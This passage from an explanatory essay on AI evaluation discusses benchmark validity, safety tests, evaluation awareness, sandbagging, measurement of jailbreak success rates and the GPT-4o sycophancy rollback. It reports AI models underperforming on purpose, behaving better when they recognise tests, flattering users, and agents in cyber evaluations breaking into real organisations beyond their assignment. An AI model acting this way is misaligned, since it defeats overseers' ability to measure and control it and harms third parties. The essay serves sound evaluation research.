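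The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 47 human patches in the sample, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. A model with 34% of its patches accepted could therefore have an adjusted rate of 43% to 63%. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, which would make the AI patches look worse by comparison, and they couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

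METR leaves open the possibility that the models could write acceptable patches. They had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. METR also accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but it objects to taking a score of 60% to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real bugs.

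The buyer can't correct his own agent's 61% by subtracting 24 points, because his firm may have lower standards than a large open-source project.

### Building models for the test

A benchmark can become less informative even if nobody leaks the answers. Bean and colleagues explain that when researchers keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark, they select the methods that happen to suit it. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, although leaked answers probably explain at least part of that drop.

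Automatic scoring may add to the problem. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that a program can check. METR suggested in 2025 that models trained this way might improve faster at passing tests than at writing documentation or readable code. If so, benchmark scores should rise faster than the rate at which maintainers accept the models' code.

METR's second study found some sign of this. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score (standard error 5.5). When METR included only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). On one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the score. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that benchmark scores overstate how many patches are acceptable than that the overstatement is growing. The gap might also narrow if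 developers started using language models as judges to reward style and documentation.

### Better benchmarks

Testers can repair a benchmark or replace its questions. Both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were meant to improve on earlier benchmarks, so the next repair may not be the last. But audits are getting easier. On SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers' judgements overlapped with the fault categories assigned by AI agents in 74% of cases. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write tasks for testing models, instead of adapting old patches whose descriptions and tests were meant for human colleagues.

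Private questions are less likely to leak. OpenAI gives the example of GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This costs much more than automatic scoring, and outsiders can't check private questions for faults. If the buyer uses bugs from his own firm's code, they won't leak as long as the code stays private, and he can check each one for faults himself.

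*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish each question with the model's answer, its score and the test conditions. As a demonstration, it introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers to over 160,000 questions.

With this data, the researchers found a problem in a task from bAbI, an older benchmark. The task is supposed to test simple deduction. For example, if sheep are afraid of mice and Jessica is a sheep, what is Jessica afraid of? When the researchers grouped questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" were in another. Some models seem to have done better on certain questions because they tended to name a particular animal, which has little to do with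 deduction and would not show up in an overall score.

Publishing questions makes leaks more likely, and SWE-bench Verified shows that the risk is real. The paper responds that developers can filter known questions out of their training data, and that evaluators can withhold some questions or delay publishing them. Filtering works only if developers do it properly. Delaying publication is safer, and it would suit a buyer who no longer needs the test after making a choice.

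Another approach is to build a benchmark for a single setting. For *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) worked with social workers in American schools. The social workers observe classrooms and use chatbots to suggest questions that will help teachers reflect on a child's behaviour, a use that public benchmarks were unlikely to cover.

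Truong and colleagues drew up a form for recording who will use the system, what a good answer contains, and what every prompt must include or may vary. Six social workers helped refine the completed form until they agreed on it. A language model then used the form and some real examples to write many more test prompts. The researchers measured how much of the subject these prompts covered, how varied they were, and whether they resembled real prompts in content and style.

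Six social workers compared samples and consistently found these prompts more realistic than prompts generated from a short description and a few examples, though each reviewed only five prompts from each method. Even with realistic prompts, somebody still has to judge the chatbot's questions, and a good result would need checking against what happens when social workers use the questions with teachers.

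### Why teams distrust leaderboards and still use them

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, none of whom reported running a large public benchmark such as MMLU on their product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Yet several teams consulted public benchmarks and leaderboards when choosing a model, and one practitioner used Hugging Face's leaderboards to narrow his search.

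A team building a chatbot for company documents wants to know whether it finds the right file, and the exam questions in a benchmark don't test that. The team also spends much of its time changing prompts and the way the system retrieves documents. These changes don't affect the model's public benchmark score, so the team can't use it to judge whether a change helped.

Choosing a shortlist is easier. Suppose model A leads model B by d points on a public benchmark, and that its lead on the team's own work is usually somewhat higher or lower. If these differences follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of σ points, then

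P(A is better for the team) = Φ(d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 10, a lead of 30 points gives A a 99.9% chance of being better for the team, but a lead of 3 points gives it only a 62% chance. This is why public scores could help the buyer shorten his list of twenty agents but not choose between the best two.

A team loses little by mistakenly dropping a good model, as long as other good ones remain. The main danger is that the public benchmark doesn't measure something important to the team, in which case the differences don't centre on zero. For example, a firm that writes Go shouldn't drop a model that is unusually good at Go because it scored low on a test made up mostly of Python.

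## What safety evaluations must establish

A buyer who wrongly rejects a good agent loses little, but a developer who wrongly concludes that an agent is harmless may not find out until someone has used it in an attack. The break-in test showed that the coding agent can sometimes get into a network when told to. The developer doesn't yet know whether the agent would ever do this unprompted, whether the finished product would refuse to help an attacker, or whether an attacker would get any further with the agent than without it.

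### Four questions and the test each needs

| Question | Suitable test | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: can the model do the dangerous thing? | Best-effort attempts with the safeguards off | Tell it to break into a simulated network |
| Propensity: does it tend to, when nobody asks? | Realistic work that gives it a chance to misbehave | Give it ordinary bugs, and leave the password to another system where it will come across it |
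| Safeguards: do they stop people who want to misuse it? | Attacks on the finished product | Have experts try to make it write malware |
| Uplift: does access to it help people do harm? | A trial that compares people with and without it | Give half a group of novices the agent and the other half only a search engine |

An agent that can break into networks but never tries to unless someone tells it to is still a misuse risk if its safeguards are weak. Propensity matters even without an attacker, because an agent that oversteps its job can do damage while working for an honest user.

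The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats the four as separate kinds of evaluation. Its guide mostly covers capability, and later publications may cover the other three. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for studying misuse: automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. Automated tests are poor at modelling the back-and-forth of real misuse. The paper also recommends that evaluators specify whose misuse they are modelling. A model that doesn't help a trained team might still help a student working alone, and the reverse is also possible.

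### What a low score is worth

As in any best-effort test, a verified success settles whether a model can do something dangerous, while the value of a failure depends on how hard the tester tried. (A success needs checking because the agent might have reached the protected file only because a tester had left a copy in the wrong folder.)

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new version can break into a network of this kind. A hasty test would catch 30% of the versions that can, and a careful one 90%. If the new version doesn't break in during the hasty test, the probability that it can falls only to 41%. If it doesn't break in during the careful test, the probability falls to 9%. A verified break-in in either test would raise the probability to 100%.

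A single positive result is less conclusive for the other questions. One verified lapse or bypass shows that a problem exists, but not how common it is. A single success proves very little about uplift, because some people succeed without a model's help.

Outsiders often can't tell a hasty test from a careful one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation. It also rarely shows whether the conclusions hold more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

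### Dangerous knowledge and practical help

Biology has had the most direct test of the difference between what a model knows and how much it helps someone. One well-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about laboratory scenarios, written by virologists with doctorates. The best models do better than experts on benchmarks of this kind. But a novice in a laboratory also has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and have the manual skill to do the work.

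*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

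The main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters, core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Measured, core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Measured, growing cells only | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Hardly anyone in either group completed the core tasks, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. The true ratio between the two groups' success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

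Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they chose after the trial, and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with AI had got that far. Together these results suggest a modest benefit, though the interval is also consistent with no benefit.

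The records suggest some reasons why access to the models didn't help more. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, those with access to the models came to think them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have helped.

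The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices in these conditions, but it doesn't establish the maximum risk. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, since newer models, specialised biology tools and more skilful users could increase the effect. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to find or build. No trial of this kind appears to have tested 2026 models, and a developer can't cite this one to show that a 2026 model is safe. A high score on a virology benchmark doesn't show how much the model would help a novice.

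### Models that recognise a test

A propensity test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested, may behave differently.

Suppose an agent strays outside its assigned job in 2% of real sessions, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. The misbehaviour rate in tests would average 0.4%, and a tester who ran 300 sessions would have a 30% chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all. If the agent recognised no tests, that chance would be 0.2%. The rule of three would mislead her because it assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the agent recognised every test, she would see no misbehaviour even in a million tests, and the 2% rate would remain unknown.

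A safety evaluation can also overstate the risk, because a model may behave badly when it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The paper reports the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

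The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. This fits an earlier finding by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues that awareness grew with size across 15 models (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*).

These scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of everyday behaviour, because the researchers asked the models directly whether a transcript came from a test. A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The results depend on which models produced the transcripts. All the models rated sessions with Claude models as more like real use than sessions with GPT or Gemini models, and this effect was large enough to change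 the ranking.

### Recognising, saying and acting

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates three easily confused things: recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it.

Some models often mention that they are being tested. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

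Other models' answers hardly ever mention being tested. Heidari and colleagues studied six models whose internal activity they could inspect. For each model they built a probe, a simple calculation that reads one pattern in that activity. Each probe separated test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness of being tested, and the probes barely helped predict which answers would show it. Benchmark questions differ from users' messages in topic and style, so the probes may partly have picked up those differences. Even so, testers can't conclude that a model didn't recognise a test just because its answers don't mention one.

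The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic used a technique called steering to weaken patterns in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity as it worked, targeting patterns linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased. This would be expected if recognising tests had been making it behave better, but weakening these patterns may also affect its judgement in other ways.

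By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on open-weight models' answers. The two results can both be right, because deleting a remark from a model's reasoning doesn't remove whatever led the model to make it.

### Deliberate underperformance

The risk in a capability test is that a model will do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers often decide which safeguards a model needs by testing it for dangerous capabilities, so a model that sandbags these tests could be released to the public without adequate safeguards.

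A model can underperform without a plan of its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out that someone could train a model to fail such tests, and that developers could also cause the problem by accident. For example, training that stops a model from openly refusing may lead it to give deliberately weak answers instead. The coding agent's developer removed the agent's refusal training before the break-in test, so the developer has to consider that some of the 37 failures might have been refusals that looked like inability.

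One way to look for sandbagging is to check for scores well below chance, a method neuropsychologists use to detect patients faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right. They would score 12 or lower only about once in 1,000 tests, so a person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to do badly. The models tended to favour certain answer positions, whatever the right answer was, so their scores didn't reveal that they were sandbagging. A more capable model could also avoid detection by aiming for 25, or for the score of a slightly weaker model.

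Testers can also keep changing the prompts and tools, or add random noise to the model's internal workings, which has sometimes brought hidden ability back. If the ability appears, they know the model has it. Evaluation awareness is most damaging to propensity tests because they have no equivalent remedy. A tester who pushes a model towards a behaviour changes the tendency she wants to measure.

### Making tests harder to recognise

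The simplest check is to read what the model wrote, or have another model scan it, for remarks about being tested. The Network advises evaluators to report any such remarks with the results.

Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test is less useful, because the question may suggest an idea it didn't have at the time. To get round this, researchers build "model organisms", which are models they train to have a trait they want to study. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one that adds optional notes about data types to its Python code in tests but not in real use. The notes show whether the model took the situation to be a test, even if it never mentions one. This helps researchers check their detection methods, but ordinary models leave no such marker.

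Evaluators can also make the test more like real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reviews several ways to do this, such as giving the model the instructions and tools it would have in a real product. It distinguishes between a model's awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment and awareness that comes from the task itself. Making the environment more realistic helps only with the first. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that in scenarios designed to tempt agents into misbehaviour, awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the setting was.

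Anthropic manually revised the scenarios in Petri, its automated tool for auditing models, to reduce how often models said they were being tested. A designer who keeps revising until these remarks stop may end up with scenarios that models still recognise as tests but don't comment on.

The most realistic material comes from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model write the next reply to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers made their predictions before seeing the outcomes. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, models show signs of evaluation awareness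 about as often in these simulations as in real traffic. But the conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data, and they show what people asked older models to do, so they are less informative about a new model with abilities that nobody has used yet.

### When a test reaches real systems

Agents are harder to test realistically because they need something to act on. If a tester connects them to real software and networks, a mistake can cause harm.

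In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the test. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's separate disclosure that its models had got into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations.

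The goals of realism and containment conflict. A sealed simulation is safer but may be easier to recognise. And if a model treats a real environment as a simulation, it may do things it would otherwise avoid.

Simulations can still reveal this kind of behaviour. In September 2026, TNW reported on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, which were run with OpenAI's cyber filters off and put no real organisation at risk. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

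### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Tests of safeguards usually produce an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a tester gets the model to fulfil. Many of these tests use jailbreaks, which alter a request or the model's settings so that the model answers something it should refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons between these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

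One problem is that a jailbreak's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. In a published comparison on a Llama 2 model, a new jailbreak had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%, but the testers had judged one answer per request for the older method and the best of 392 for the new one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took harmful requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times with the model's randomness set high. They got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Much of the success credited to jailbreak methods may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

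Some requests labeled "harmful" are also harmless. The same study included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. It also reported that jailbreaks got models to break OpenAI's rules on political activities over 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found only one that a model would clearly break the rules by answering. Seven were borderline and two were fine.

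The third problem is the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether an attack succeeded. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally safe. The judge's error rates below follow from their figures.

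| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers it counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about its answers. This can happen in practice. Claude 2.1, for example, had an unusual way of responding safely that judges often mistook for a harmful answer. If people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each system, a tester can estimate both error rates and correct for them:

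α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For both systems, this gives 50%.

These objections apply to comparisons, but much red-teaming aims to find vulnerabilities the developer can fix. A single verified jailbreak reveals one, whatever the overall success rate. The developer can also compare two versions of its own product if it keeps the requests, the number of attempts and the judge the same, and checks the judge's errors on each version.

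### Safety scores that follow general ability

Even a well-measured safety score may mostly reflect how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general capability and compared it with the same models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability, so a company could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

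A correlation doesn't make a safety benchmark worthless. If a more capable model gives fewer false medical answers, its users really are safer. But the score then says little about whether any work on safety helped. To find out, a developer can ask how much of an improvement is left after allowing for capability:

unexplained change = change in safety score − b × change in capability,

where b is the usual rise in the safety score for each extra point of capability. If b is 0.5, and a new model is 20 points more capable and scores 11 points higher on safety, only 1 of the 11 points needs another explanation. Comparing the same model before and after safety training is simpler still.

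Later research on evaluation awareness found that newer and larger models are better at recognising tests, so a propensity score could rise with capability even if behaviour in real use stayed the same. Adjusting the score for capability would remove some of this effect on average, but it wouldn't show how a new model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

### What the EU code requires

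According to the Network, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU code requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

The developer's break-in test would lack internal validity if the agent had got in through a flaw that existed only because of how the safety team built the simulation. It would lack external validity if real companies had staff watching for intruders and the simulated one didn't, since the agent might succeed less often against real companies. A propensity test would also lack external validity if the agent behaved well only because it recognised the test.

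Reproducibility means that another team can repeat the test and get a consistent result, though not necessarily the same number. A team that made only 20 attempts might see no successes, which wouldn't contradict the developer's 3 successes in 40.

The other team would also need the version without refusal training, the simulated network and the exact settings. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers do give deeper access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also strongly influence what the assessors test, when they test it and what they publish.

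## Combining the evidence in a deployment decision

A company deciding whether to release a model usually has all three kinds of evidence, and they may not agree. In April 2025, a new version of OpenAI's model had good test scores and users liked it, but a few experienced testers felt that something was off. OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

### The GPT-4o update

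In the year after GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, such as fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback.

One change in the update added a reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, the model writes responses, several signals rate them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

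OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a launch:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, which staff call "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers spend time talking to the model | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
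| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure mentioned |
| A/B test | A small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

Some of the expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the deployment process measured sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether the testers' unease alone was enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well.

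The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see there was a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

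OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

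### Did vibes beat metrics?

The testers in this episode noticed something that the scores didn't reflect, and OpenAI says they were picking up on a blind spot in its other evaluations. But the testers didn't know what they had noticed, so the episode doesn't show that vibe checks are better than metrics. A complaint that a model feels slightly off could be about sycophancy or about the model using more bullet points.

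OpenAI had no metric for sycophancy. It could have written a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes something foolish, and counted how often the old and new versions encouraged it. Nobody knows whether that test would have done better or worse than the testers.

The A/B test also depended on informal judgements, since a user who clicks thumbs-up is recording a quick impression of an answer. OpenAI was therefore partly choosing between the impressions of a few experts and those of many users. The users were poor judges of this flaw because people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also just trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it should have expected better ratings in the A/B test even if the answers had not improved in any other way.

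The episode is also a single case, and people remember it because it went badly. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers felt the same unease about updates that turned out well.

The testers' unease was a good reason to look further. OpenAI could have read a few hundred conversations from the A/B test, or asked the testers which answers had bothered them. That might have taken a few days, and it would have given OpenAI a specific concern to test before it decided whether to deploy.

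### When to delay a release

A simple rule for such decisions is to delay when

p × C > D,

where p is the probability that the model has a serious flaw, C is the cost of releasing it with the flaw, and D is the cost of the delay. Dividing both sides by C gives a threshold: delay when p is greater than D/C.

In this invented example, a company has an update ready for release. A serious flaw would cost $2 million in repairs, refunds and lost customers, and a two-week delay would cost $200,000, so the threshold for delaying is a 10% chance of a serious flaw. In the past, 5% of the company's updates have had one. The expected loss from releasing this update is therefore $100,000, which is less than the cost of a delay, so the company should release it.

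Then an experienced tester complains. If her complaints have a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability of a flaw rises from 5% to about 14%. The expected loss rises to about $270,000, which is more than the delay would cost, so the company should wait.

The same complaint can lead to a different decision when the costs change:

| Situation | Cost of a flaw | Cost of delay | Threshold | Before the complaint (5%) | After it (14%) |
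|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | $2 million | $200,000 | 10% | Release | Delay |
| Irreversible harm | $20 million | $200,000 | 1% | Delay | Delay |
| Expensive delay | $2 million | $600,000 | 30% | Release | Release |

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a company that publishes a model's files can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so harm is harder to reverse. With a threshold of 1%, that company should delay even if nobody has complained. A favourable verdict from the tester would lower the probability only to about 2.6%. To bring it below 1%, three testers with the same record would all have to find nothing wrong, working independently.

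Delay might be harmful because the update closes a security hole in the current version. In that case, one complaint wouldn't be enough to justify waiting, but a second, independent complaint would raise the probability to 32%, just over the threshold.

The rule assumes that the company will use the delay to find and fix the flaw. If it has only a 50% chance of doing so, the delay is worth half as much and the threshold doubles, to 20% for the ordinary update, so the complaint would no longer justify a delay. A tester who can point to a bad answer is therefore more useful than one who only has a feeling, even if both are right equally often, because the bad answer makes the flaw easier to find and fix.

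A quick test can be better than either choice. Suppose a one-day test catches 90% of flawed updates and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If the update passes, the probability of a flaw falls from 14% to under 2%. If it fails, the probability rises to 74%. Either result leaves the company much surer which side of the 10% threshold it is on, after a delay of one day instead of two weeks.

The costs are harder to estimate than the example suggests. The company pays for the delay but its users suffer much of the harm, so it will set the threshold too high if it counts only its own losses. A flattering chatbot may even increase revenue while it encourages someone in distress to do something rash. The company can also choose figures that justify what it already wants to do, so it should write them down before it sees the results. For the worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, nobody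 can estimate C credibly, so it makes more sense to decide what evidence of safety to require before release.

### What each kind of evidence is good for

These are rough judgements about typical cases:

| | Informal check | Capability benchmark | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to days | Slow to build, then often hours to run | Hours for a fixed set of prompts, weeks or months for expert attacks and trials |
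| Cost | Low, mainly the tester's time | High to build, lower to repeat | Often high, because of experts and secure test environments |
| Coverage | Few cases, but any quality the tester can notice | Many cases, but only the qualities it scores | Chosen dangers, sometimes in depth |
| Repeatability | Poor, unless the tester keeps prompts and records | Good with the same harness and settings | Good for fixed tests, poor for open-ended attacks |
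| Resistance to gaming | Private prompts are hard to train for, but charm can mislead the tester | Poor once the test is public and developers aim for it | Poor if the model recognises the test |
| Revealing the unexpected | Good | Poor, unless someone reads the outputs | Good for open-ended attacks, poor for fixed tests |

Different kinds of evidence complement each other best when they have different weaknesses, because a second favourable result adds little if both tests would miss the same flaw. The GPT-4o update did well in both OpenAI's offline evaluations and its A/B test, but neither could show that it was sycophantic.

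A company shouldn't average the results into one overall score. If an agent fixes 10% more bugs but sometimes deletes a customer's files, the extra fixes don't make up for the deletions. The company needs to know about both and decide whether it can prevent the deletions, for example by taking away the agent's permission to delete files.

### A workable order

Informal checks are cheap and good at revealing surprises, so they belong at the beginning. The developer of the coding agent could test a new version in five steps:

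1. Informal exploration. Engineers from several teams use the agent for a few days without seeing its benchmark scores. Each writes down her verdict before she talks to the others. One of them notices that the agent renames things nobody asked it to touch.
2. Written criteria. The team turns this into a requirement that the agent changes only what the task needs, with examples of changes that pass and fail. It also decides how many failures it will accept and what it will do if there are more.
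3. A targeted test. The old and new versions attempt the same 200 tasks. If the old version makes unwanted changes in 10% of them and the new one in 25%, the difference is too large to blame on luck. With only 20 tasks, the same rates would mean two failures against five, which could easily be chance. The developer also runs its break-in and safeguard tests at this point, before any customer has access.
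4. Staged release. The developer gives the new version to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. At each stage it checks the written criteria as well as whether customers are happy.
5. Monitoring. After the full release, the developer keeps looking for unwanted changes and for problems nobody predicted. Somebody has the authority to restore the old version at any hour. When a new kind of problem appears, the team writes a criterion for it and adds it to the targeted test.

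OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was already a small staged release, but it didn't prevent the wider release because it mainly measured whether users liked the model. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a researcher in legal technology who found thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of little use, because a legal answer can go wrong in several specific ways and the rating doesn't show which. Some teams add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction. This would help with known problems, but a user who enjoys flattery wouldn't report it.

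OpenAI took the last steps more thoroughly with GPT-6 Astra. Before release, it simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its monitoring flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then added monitoring for such behaviour whenever outside customers used Astra with tools. The comparison between the models could mislead if the monitoring missed more of one model's misbehaviour than the other's.

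A buyer can follow the same order. Before giving an agent to all 400 programmers, he could let 20 of them use it for a month and negotiate a contract that is easy to leave. Both would limit the damage from a mistake. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees said that the right evaluation strategy "has to be proportional to what is at stake". The engineer who only wants a tool for herself can stop after the first step.

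### Results that should block a release

Some results are serious enough to stop a release until the developer has fixed the problem. Others should start an investigation:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The model has a verified dangerous ability, and no adequate safeguard controls it | Block |
| Testers can repeatedly bypass a safeguard against severe harm | Block |
| The model fails a criterion the team had called essential | Block |
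| A required safety test is missing or invalid | Block |
| An experienced tester feels that something is wrong but can't say what | Investigate |
| Different kinds of evidence disagree | Investigate |
| A benchmark score drops unexpectedly | Investigate |
| The model shows signs of recognising a safety test | Investigate, and don't rely on the good result |
| The model leads a rival by two points on a public benchmark | Neither |

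A block needs a condition for lifting it. The developer of the coding agent, for example, should say what its new monitoring must achieve before the wider release, such as catching 95% of simulated attacks before the agent reaches the protected file. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter safety and security requirements for their training environment. It restarted a large run on 28 August.

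An investigation needs an owner, a deadline and a question. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have given one person three days to find out what the testers disliked, and postponed the launch until that deadline. This would fit OpenAI's later promise to block launches based on qualitative signals. A vague complaint would delay a release by a few days, and only a confirmed problem would delay it longer.

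### The results-actionability gap

Even a team that agrees something is wrong may not know what to do next. Van der Maden and colleagues give two main reasons for this results-actionability gap.

An impression such as "it doesn't feel right" is ambiguous because it is about the whole product and doesn't point to any part of it. Even a precise result can have many causes. A bad answer may come from the model, the wording of the prompt, the amount of randomness, or the way the system retrieves documents. A designer of municipal services said that a score of 4.6 out of 10 doesn't help a team improve a product if the team doesn't know what caused the score.

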